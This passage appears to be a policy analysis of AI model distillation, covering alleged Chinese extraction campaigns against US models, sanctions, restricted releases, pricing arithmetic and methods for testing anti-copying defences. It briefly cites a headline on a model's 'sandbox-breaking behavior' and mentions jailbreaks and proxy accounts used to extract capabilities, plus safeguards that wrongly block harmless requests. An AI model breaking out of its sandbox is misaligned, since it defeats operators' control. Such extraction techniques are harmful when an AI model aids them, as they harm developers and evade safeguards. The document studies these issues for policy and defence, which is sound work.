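Sokhansanj points out that American developers built their models partly from other people's work, including open-source software, published research and a vast body of human writing, and that they use customers' conversations to improve their products. He argues that it would be unfair to let them learn from everyone and then give them broad new rights to stop others from learning from their models. Just Security, which supports sanctions, calls the developers' training on scraped internet data an obvious counterargument.

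American companies copy one another too. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

Developers can answer that reading a public web page is very different from opening thousands of accounts under false names. The methods do differ, but both can involve using other people's work without permission, since many authors never agreed to let AI companies train on their writing. The objection is therefore a strong argument against a new property right in model outputs, which would protect developers from the kind of learning they relied on themselves. It is a weak argument against rules on stolen cards and false identities, because those rules apply no matter why the account holder wants the answers.

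### Sharing evidence between competitors

A copier can spread requests across several developers so that none of them sees enough to act. If the developers compare payment details, internet addresses and the names of proxy services, they can find links that none of them could find alone. Anthropic's attributions in February 2026 relied partly on information from other companies.

The Frontier Model Forum is a natural place for this exchange because its members are the companies that copiers target. Its February brief gives them common terms for the methods. One method is to have the target model criticise and improve a sample of reasoning. Another is to train a program to tell the target model's answers from the student model's, then train the student until the program can't. Because these methods also have honest uses, evidence about accounts is more useful for identifying copiers than evidence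 that someone used the methods.

Antitrust law limits what competitors can do together. If several developers agree to refuse the same customer, they may be excluding a rival from the market, since a suspected copier is often a potential rival. Sharing flags could also harm honest companies. In the earlier example, only 47% of a detector's flags were right. If developers acted on each other's flags without further checks, an honest start-up flagged by mistake at one company could lose access to every leading model at once. Developers would do better to share the underlying evidence and decide separately whether to close an account.

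Sokhansanj favours a narrow legal protection for this kind of sharing. American law already exempts some sharing of cybersecurity information from antitrust rules, but when he wrote, the exemption was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. It is also unclear how well the exemption fits distillation, because a request for help with a program doesn't resemble an ordinary cyberattack.

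### The April memo and the September advisory

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memo about distillation. He accused groups based mainly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He planned to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies and help them develop defences. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the administration would also help companies coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

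The government made much more specific accusations on 8 September. In their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to American water utilities, gives the advisory's number as AA26-251A. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that copying was the core of their development strategy.

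They recommended three actions to American developers:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed or subscriptions with unusually heavy use.
- Subtly alter the responses to suspected copiers, to make the copying less worthwhile.
- Share information with other developers, cloud companies and the services that resell access to several models.

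The agencies also reported that copiers check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures. Crudely altering answers may therefore fail to stop the best-organised copiers while harming honest customers who have no such checks.

The advisory's lists of copied models need careful reading. The advisory includes GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released R1. GPT-5 can't have helped train the original R1, though DeepSeek could have used it for later versions of either model. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would normally count as authorised distillation under the Forum's definition. Outsiders therefore need dates and evidence for each model rather than a single list,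 though these details don't refute the main accusation.

### Sanctions and China's reply

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions. The government can also act under existing law, and Just Security proposes starting with the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to listed companies. To add a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy. That is far easier to show than trade-secret theft in court.

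If copying continued, the president would next issue an order under emergency economic powers. It would let the government penalise executives, researchers and proxy operators, and stop American cloud companies from supplying the laboratories with computing power for training. The last step would block the laboratories' assets and their dealings with Americans. Just Security recommends that the government state at each step what a company must do to have the penalties lifted.

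Past listings give some reason to doubt the first step. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but Anthropic still accused it of copying in 2026. Listed companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The threat of listing is weaker still if the government doesn't carry it out. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported in June that an official committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

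The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported that the White House had accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and the Entity List, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP". Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's performance to original changes to its architecture, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*.

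China's commerce ministry called the American position "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures. The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* quotes the ministry as saying that the accusations lacked a factual and legal basis, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. That may well be true, but the comparison is imperfect because many Chinese models are open-weight, with licences that often allow distillation, whereas American developers forbid the uses they complain about. The threat of countermeasures is more serious. Just Security warns that China could restrict exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few alternative sources.

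American officials have meanwhile restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent. A Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that it requires licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* adds that some existing suppliers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing it wants, so officials can enforce it without proving that anyone copied a model.

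## Restricting what is sold, to whom and when

A developer can also make copying harder by changing what it sells. It can delay its strongest model, sell it only to customers it has vetted, or sell a weaker version. It can also sell finished products instead of API access, or charge other companies for permission to train on its answers. Each of these keeps something from copiers, but most also turn away paying customers.

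### Three limited releases

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a small group early access to a strong new model. Their main stated reason was safety, especially the risk of cyberattacks.

| Model | First customers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations, from April | Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is for vetted organisations. Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, is on general sale |
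| GPT-6 Astra | Vetted members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, in September | The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Daybreak members can get a special version, GPT-6 Cyber |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind programme, from 30 September | On sale to API customers and paying subscribers since October |

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities in testing. OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical, and Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) covered the model's release the next day. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that Google called for a phased release of Argon and used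 early customers' feedback to improve its safeguards.

The companies designed these limits to address cyber risk, so the limits slowed other copying only incidentally. A copier who wanted Mythos Preview's programming ability had to wait about two months, until Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 77.8% for Mythos Preview.

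The limits protect hacking skills for longer, but only in the models they cover. The Tribune reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu extracted such skills from leading American models to develop its GLM-5.3 model. An American testing centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had assessed.

### Selling later

Delaying a model's release withholds the whole model from copiers, but they can start copying almost as soon as it is released, as MiniMax allegedly did.

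Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Argon's wider release came only two weeks after the restricted one. Google also set a low opening price of $10 per million output tokens, which doubles after 30 November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. At the opening price, the 16 million short answers in the earlier example would have cost a copier $320,000.

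A developer that delays a model's release loses sales, but it can use the model internally in the meantime. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when Google announced it. Google says Argon helped raise the amount of code its agents submitted internally by more than 35%.

Both customers and outside testers have to wait for access. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) points out that Google had published Argon's results itself and that few outsiders could check them. Governments also impose delays. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks in June to comply with American export controls.

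### Selling only to vetted customers

Vetting makes it harder for a copier to get an account, and a short customer list is easier to watch. Google also forbids Fairwind members from reselling or sharing their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. So a transfer station would have to find a member willing to break that rule.

This protection weakens as the list of approved organisations grows. Suppose each one has a 0.1% chance of leaking its access to a copier, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000.

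Developers have good reasons to give more customers access. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's limited programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. A company outside the programme couldn't use the model to check its own software for flaws. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams that use Amazon's cloud for American government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

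OpenAI divides its vetted customers into two levels. Daybreak Blue offers general models adapted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models specially trained to find and test vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, directs customers who want the model of that name to Daybreak. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, describes the model as a version of Astra.

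A developer can charge vetted customers more, as Anthropic did at first. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) says that Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview cost over $100. Even at that price, 200 customers would have to buy a great deal to replace the revenue from a mass market.

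### Selling a weaker version

A developer could keep its best model for itself and sell a smaller one distilled from it. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-weight student that came within nine points of R1 in contest mathematics and programming. If DeepSeek had sold access only to the student, its customers and anyone who copied the student would still have got most of R1's ability in those subjects.

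The developer keeps the hardest tasks to itself, but customers pay the most for those tasks. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 5.5. If Anthropic withdrew Fable and its customers bought the same number of tokens from Opus, they would pay Anthropic half as much, although Anthropic would probably save something on running costs.

A more selective approach is to leave certain skills out of the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. These included improving the design of language models and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic limited these skills because they could accelerate AI development. The company says the two models are about as good at this work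 as Opus 5.5, and that the change did not affect related skills such as agentic coding.

If a model can't design language models, a copier can't extract that skill from it, whatever account the copier uses. Most customers never design a language model, so leaving the skill out probably loses little revenue, but academic AI researchers lose a useful tool. The developer loses it too, unless it trains a separate version for its own staff.

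Safeguards are a more flexible way to withhold skills, because the developer can adjust them after release. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic expected its safeguards to interrupt fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

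### Selling the work instead of the model

A developer that sells a finished product instead of API access can limit which tasks customers use the model for and show them only the results. Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Anthropic lets large business customers use Mythos 5.2 through this product even if they are outside its verification programme.

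How well a finished product protects the model behind it depends on how narrow the product is. Someone trying to copy the model through Claude Security could submit code and collect the reports, but couldn't ask for 100,000 chemistry answers. Claude Code is also a finished product, but its users can give it almost any programming task and record its commands and edits.

Products could earn more than API access in some markets, but a developer that gave up its API would lose a lot of revenue first. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that relays reporting by The Information. If half of that came from the API, a share invented for this example, closing the API would cost Anthropic about $1.9 billion a month.

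Restricting sales would shut out companies that build their own products on the API. Canva, which makes design software, already competes with an Anthropic application. The legal AI company Harvey and the coding company Cursor have started to train their own models. Model developers don't have to weaken the model in their own applications as they do for API customers, which gives them an advantage over the companies they supply. A dominant supplier that used this advantage to hold back competitors could face an antitrust investigation.

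### Selling the right to learn

A developer could instead let some companies train on its model's answers for a fee. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* proposes this for verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The access would cover defined capabilities and could lag behind the newest model. Developers would meter and audit it, and could exclude the most sensitive biological and hacking skills.

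Sequoia argues that American companies already learn from Chinese models, which may themselves have learned from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 when it began fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. This was legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their models' answers this way. If developers don't voluntarily offer licences for such use, Sequoia suggests that the government could make them a condition of large federal AI contracts.

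Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and start-ups like those it funds would be among the buyers. Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, which also invests in start-ups. According to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), he has called for an "American distillation regime". Their financial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the developers would bear most of the risk.

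Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, doubts that buyers would gain much from distillation in the long run. In Semafor's *Mustafa Suleyman’s case against open-source AI shortcuts*, he says relying on it often leads to a dead end and that Microsoft is building its own models with "zero distillation". Microsoft has a commercial reason to praise expensive independent training. Distillation does work for small models with specific tasks, according to the article, and many companies may need nothing more.

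Licensing gives the buyer what the other measures try to withhold, so the developer has to control what happens to the resulting model. Sequoia would allow licensees to publish their weights. Anyone trying to copy the licensed capability could then download it for free, and the developer would have been paid only once.

### Models that may be too valuable to sell

Some commentators expect developers to stop selling their best models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best strategy depends on the competition. A company with a long lead can sell its model at a high price. If several companies have equally good models, they earn little from the models and profit from products built on them. A company with a narrow lead might do best to keep its model to itself and use it to build products that its competitors can't match.

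Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) adds that secrecy would prevent distillation, but warns that the developers would become conglomerates with an advantage over nearly every other business.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects release to become less attractive as AI speeds up AI research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) notes that a public release requires work such as building safeguards and arranging secure access through cloud companies. That work slows development of the next model, which may be worth far more than extra sales of the current one.

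This argument has good replies. Sales pay for the chips and staff that train the next model, and investors may be reluctant to replace that income for years. If a developer stops selling, its customers can go to a rival whose model is nearly as good. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of keeping the best AI private, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands".

Public use also shows the developer where its model fails. How useful this is depends on what the developer may do with the data. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to find new attacks and reduce false alarms, but says it won't train on the data.

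A developer that kept its model private would also have to be good at its customers' businesses. The owner of a shopping centre could run every shop in it, but usually rents the space to people who know their trade. Keeping a model private makes sense mainly for uses that lose value when others share them. For example, a trading firm that finds a small price difference between two markets earns less once its competitors trade on it too. A developer could therefore reserve a model for a few such uses and still sell access to it, or to a slightly weaker one, for everything else.

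Safety may prove a stronger reason to withhold a model than the risk of copying. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. One proposal was to keep the strongest models internal and give outsiders only products built on them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

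Patel goes further and argues that if a model is too dangerous to release to the public, it is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. He would bar companies from using a model this way until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. This would give copiers three months with each new model before its developer could use it to build the next one. Patel would allow the public version to refuse to do advanced AI research, which would protect some of the model's most valuable skills from being copied.

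### What a longer lead is worth

A simple calculation helps to compare these choices. Suppose a new model earns its developer a margin, meaning revenue minus running costs, of $1 billion a month until a copy appears and $0.4 billion a month afterwards. These figures are invented. If the developer sells the model for *T* months and is ahead for *L* of them, its total margin in billions of dollars is

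1 × *L* + 0.4 × (*T* − *L*) = 0.4*T* + 0.6*L*

Each extra month of lead is therefore worth $0.6 billion. Suppose a protective measure costs 2% of the margin while the lead lasts, and extends the lead from four months to five. The developer gains $0.6 billion from the extra month and spends $0.1 billion on the measure. If copiers turn to another provider and the lead stays at four months, the developer loses $0.08 billion.

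The measure is worth trying if its probability of working, *p*, satisfies

0.5*p* > 0.08(1 − *p*)

or if *p* is more than about 14%. So a cheap measure can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If it cost more than 12% of the margin, it would lose money even if it were certain to add the month.

The larger restrictions look much worse on these figures:

- **A month's delay** brings in nothing that month. If the copy also arrives a month later, the lead is still four months and the developer loses $0.4 billion. If rivals catch up on the original date through their own research, it loses $1 billion.
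- **Vetted sales only** would have to earn $0.6 billion a month to match open sale over a year, even if they prevented copying completely. With 200 customers, that is $3 million of margin from each, every month.
- **A training licence** that shortens the lead by one month has to bring in at least $0.6 billion. One that starts after copies are already on the market could be much cheaper.

The calculation assumes that copying ends the lead. If a rival's own research would end it in the fourth month anyway, protecting against copying gains nothing. The calculation also leaves out what the developer earns by using the model internally during a delay, which could make the delay worthwhile.

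### When copiers can go elsewhere

Whether a measure extends a developer's lead depends partly on other developers. Suppose two developers sell equally good models, and a copy of either model would end the lead for both. The table shows what one developer gains or loses from the 2% measure.

| | The other developer protects its model | The other developer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It protects its model | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $0.08 billion |
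| It doesn't | No change | No change |

Each developer does best if both protect their models, but neither wants to be the only one. A developer can't benefit from leaving its model open while the other protects its own, because copiers would use the open model and end the lead for both. The decision therefore depends on how confident each developer is that the others will protect their models. With one other developer, protection is worthwhile if there is at least a 14% chance that the other will also protect its model. With six others acting independently, each would have to be at least 72% likely to do so.

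The companies also have different interests. A developer whose model is behind has no lead to protect, so protection only costs it money, yet its model may still be good enough for others to train on. Cloud companies that resell someone else's model have less reason to turn copiers away. A company that publishes its weights can't restrict copying at all.

Copiers can switch between several strong models, as Zhipu reportedly did. Argon matched Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's combined index of several tests, and cost 60% as much per task at its launch prices. A developer acting alone can still protect a skill if no other developer's model comes close to its own, but such a lead may last only a few months.

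Anthropic says model developers and cloud companies need to work together. They could agree on a minimum level of protection, within the limits of antitrust law, or a government could require one. An agreement to withhold the best models would be much harder to keep. If all but one developer stopped selling API access, the remaining seller would gain their customers and could raise its prices, so every developer would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

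## Judging whether the protection works

Every defence has drawbacks for the developer or its customers, so the developer needs to know how much protection the defence provides. Companies have published impressive percentages, but readers can conclude little from them without knowing what the company measured and what kind of copier it faced.

### Questions to ask of a claim

An evaluator should start with the measurement. The table lists the main options, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to collect.

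| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | The filter stops some attempts | The attempts that succeeded |
| Tokens extracted | Detected copying has fallen on this platform | Undetected copying, and copying from other providers |
| Cost per usable answer | Each answer costs a copier more | Whether the copier can still afford enough of them |
| Student performance | Models trained on the answers are weaker | Training that the copier does afterwards |
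| Months of lead | Rivals take longer to catch up | Other reasons for the delay |

Sharply cutting the number of tokens a copier collects can reduce the student model's performance by a much smaller proportion. In the 2025 maths experiments, the first 1,000 reasoning traces seem to have helped about as much as the next 800,000, so a copier who lost 99.9% of the data might keep half the benefit. Anthropic's October 2026 reduction is measured in tokens, so we can't tell from it how much weaker the resulting copies were.

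The evaluator should then ask which copier the defence was tested against. Libon and colleagues want every claim to state the query budget, the data budget and the interface, since changing any of them can reverse the result. They also want tests in which the copier adapts to the defence. Defences have repeatedly worked against a fixed attack and later failed against one designed to beat them. This happened with image classifiers, filters meant to stop AI models from imitating artists, and safeguards against jailbreaks. Libon and colleagues warn that an overstated defence could be worse than none, because policymakers and lawyers may rely on it and investment in better ones may stop.

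It also matters who checked. Toner was careful to tell the Senate that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure were ones Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". An outside auditor could test Anthropic's judgments by independently classifying a random sample of accounts, including some Anthropic considered honest.

Finally, the evaluator should ask what honest customers lost and how the developer measured this. A false-positive rate based on complaints will be too low, because many people who lose one answer just try again. It is better to have staff review a random sample of blocked requests. The developer should also report how many customers had at least one request wrongly blocked, since a low rate per request can hide a heavy burden on a few customers.

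### When detected copying falls

Suppose copiers send a developer 100 million requests a month, and it detects 80% of them. It counts 80 million. After it introduces a new defence, the count falls to 8 million. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Copiers have given up on most of their requests and now send 10 million, of which the developer still detects 80%.
- Copiers still send 100 million, but have learned to look like ordinary customers, and the developer detects only 8%.
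- Copiers send 10 million to this developer and the other 90 million to a competitor.

The developer's count is the same in all three cases. Rising counts are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's figure of over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba may reflect more copying than in February, better detection, or both.

A developer can test for evasion by hiring teams to copy its model without telling the staff who look for copiers. If the staff catch eight of ten planted campaigns both before and after the fall in detected copying, evasion becomes a less likely explanation. But real copiers may be harder to catch than hired ones. Several developers would have to compare their counts over the same months to find out whether copiers have moved to another developer's model. Grey-market prices could provide another clue, because sellers should charge more for reasoning traces if these have become harder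 to get.

### A test that would answer the question

The most direct way to measure a defence is to try copying the model with and without it. An evaluator would give several teams the same base model and the same budget, say $500,000 each. One group of teams would collect answers from the closed model with the defence off, and another with it on. A third group would spend the money on the best alternative, such as running an open-weight model and training on its answers.

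The teams need the same budget rather than the same number of answers, because a defence that blocks requests or closes accounts makes each answer more expensive and so leaves a team with a smaller training set. The teams should also be free to clean their data, repeat requests and change their approach when something fails.

Each student would then go through the same reinforcement learning, because Javaheri and colleagues found that later training can undo a defence's apparent effect. The evaluator would compare the students on new, private tasks that no team had sent to the teacher, so that a student couldn't score well by remembering particular answers.

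Let *S*off and *S*on be the average scores with the defence off and on, and *S*alt the score of students trained on the alternative. The share of the copier's advantage that the defence removes is

(*S*off − *S*on) / (*S*off − *S*alt)

If a copier's model scores 62 when trained on the undefended closed model's outputs, 59 when trained on the defended model's outputs, and 56 when trained on an open-weight model's outputs, the defence has removed half of what the copier gains by choosing the closed model. The open-weight score matters because a copier who can't use one teacher will train on another. If that score were 61, the undefended closed model would give copiers an advantage of only one point, and there would be little to protect.

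The evaluator can also express the result as a cost. If a student trained for $500,000 with the defence in place does only as well as one trained for $100,000 without it, the defence has made copying five times as expensive.

### Why nobody has published it

The test needs many questions. With scores around 60%, an evaluator needs about 2,100 of them before a three-point difference between two students is twice its standard error, so the 30 problems in the AIME contest are far too few. Each group also needs several students, because training results vary from run to run.

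Training is the largest expense. Training three students in each of three groups would take nine runs. At the $294,000 DeepSeek reported for turning its base model into R1, the nine runs would cost about $2.6 million, plus up to $4.5 million for the teams' budgets. A student near the current frontier would probably cost much more.

People who are good enough at copying are also hard to find. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand return to the trouble open projects have had with stronger teacher models. Lambert isn't sure that full reasoning traces from Claude or Gemini would make his group's Olmo model smarter. An evaluator with an unsuitable training method might therefore find that copying gives no benefit even without a defence, and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

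Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a simpler experiment that would compare a student model trained on 10 million tokens from the latest Claude with one trained on the same amount from a much older open model. He calls the result an open question and doubts that anyone will publish it, because they would have to reveal how they extracted the data. Chinese laboratories may already know the answer from their own work.

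A developer could run the full test most easily, since it has the chips and can switch its defences off. But it has a reason to publish only good results. A government laboratory or an independent institute would be more credible if the developer gave it permission to copy the model and access to two versions of the API, without revealing which one had the defence. It could publish the student models' scores while keeping successful attacks private. University researchers could do the same with smaller models, although their results might not hold for larger ones.

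### Core or supplement

Without such a test, people disagree widely about how much copying helps rivals. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called copying "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence that the companies wanted the answers. But a company can spend heavily on something that adds little to its product. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out data acquired through copying. At $20 per million tokens, however, DeepSeek would have needed to buy 280 billion tokens of answers to double that figure.

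SCSP, an American technology-policy think tank, published a report on the subject in October 2026. The online companion to the report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to four Chinese companies. It labels the exchanges as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified. The total leaves out Anthropic's larger September figures.

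SCSP also compares American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 tests. By its figures, Chinese models trailed by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because the scores can't separate the effect of copying from that of Chinese companies' own engineering. Copying may still have helped while the gap widened, since American developers were improving their models at the same time.

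Lambert is the best-known sceptic. He thinks a Chinese laboratory can gain a few months in a particular area from Claude's answers, but that reinforcement learning now matters more. He also thinks the strongest closed models cost too much to use as graders in reinforcement learning. A large run may involve 20 to 40 million attempts, according to Lambert and Brand, and grading them with a closed model would be slow as well as expensive.

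The cost argument is weaker than it sounds, because a large laboratory could afford to use Opus 5.5 as a grader. If the model read 50,000 tokens and wrote 500 for each of 30 million attempts, the grading would cost about $6.3 million at list prices, and a proxy's discount could lower that a great deal. Speed is a better objection, because the student's training may have to wait for the grades, and a smaller grader running beside the student would return them sooner.

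Lambert and Brand also ask why other companies haven't caught up with the best Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can collect answers from those models, so if answers were enough, many companies should have matched them. This is a good argument against the claim that copying alone can produce a leading model, but it doesn't show how much copying adds for a company that already has a strong base model and good reinforcement learning.

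Other sceptics think Chinese laboratories could replace what they copy. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, American developers pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and Chinese laboratories could hire Chinese experts to do the same, but they copy models mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that an end to copying would set the laboratories back temporarily, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies that have their own data.

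In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tentatively guesses that training on a stronger model's answers can cut the computing power a laboratory needs severalfold, but not tenfold. Part of his evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. He treats that saving as an upper limit because Olmo 3's developers also used other methods. By comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If Ho is right, copying is a valuable supplement but can't replace a laboratory's own training.

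### The case of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a useful test of these views because the American government named both the teacher and the student. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, when *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's best public model. Six days later Michael Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also defended the legitimate use of distillation to make smaller, more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

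Some researchers answered that there hadn't been time. *Moonshot Distilled Anthropic's Fable*, a blog post by Eden AI, which sells access to AI models, quotes Snorkel AI co-founder Braden Hancock. He said that Fable had been public only since 1 July and that nobody could collect the data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

That date is probably when Anthropic restored access after the suspension in June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) already included a score for Fable 5 in data from 17 June. Because the suspension lasted almost three weeks, Fable must have first gone on sale about five weeks before K3, though customers could use it for only about half that time.

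Five weeks is long enough to collect answers and use them in a late stage of training. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, a copier could collect 800,000 answers in under seven hours, and fine-tuning on a small set can be quick. But five weeks is too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, and it leaves little time for the long reinforcement learning that normally follows fine-tuning. Lambert, writing on Substack as natolambert, concludes that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 but could help later models. Kratsios could therefore be right that Moonshot used Fable's answers, even if they made little difference to K3.

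K3's performance doesn't require a special explanation, because it trailed the leading models by about as much as the best open-weight models usually do. SCSP gives K3 an ECI score of 158, against 163 for Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out 12 weeks before K3, had already scored 158 in Epoch AI's May table.

Moonshot more plausibly trained K3 on answers from older Claude models. Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of collecting 3.4 million exchanges, which would have left months to use them in training K3. Moonshot may also have had better hardware than outsiders assumed. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios also accused it of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If that is true, part of K3's strength came from computing power, and restricting Claude's answers would not have removed it. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told DW that much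 of Kimi's success was due to talent, infrastructure and resources.

Moonshot credited its own changes to K3's architecture. The September advisory still repeated the charge, alleging that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3. For Moonshot, it gives neither the number of exchanges nor their dates.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a claim that outsiders could check more easily. Eden AI quotes him as saying that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but notes that the Treasury didn't specify what they were. If he meant a statistical watermark, its owner could test K3's published weights for it and let an independent expert repeat the test. Together with dated records of Moonshot's requests, a positive result could show that K3 was trained on Fable's answers, but not how much those answers improved it.

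### What the lag of open-weight models can't show

How far rivals lag behind is an appealing but possibly misleading measure of whether defences work. Epoch estimates this lag for open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese companies. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

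The table compares Epoch's results with other estimates.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | The same months, if the open model must actually score higher | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on another combined index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
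| Just Security | Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | about 7 months |

The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on the method, and the true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* reports that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. Epoch suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for public tests, and notes that closed developers don't always release their best models.

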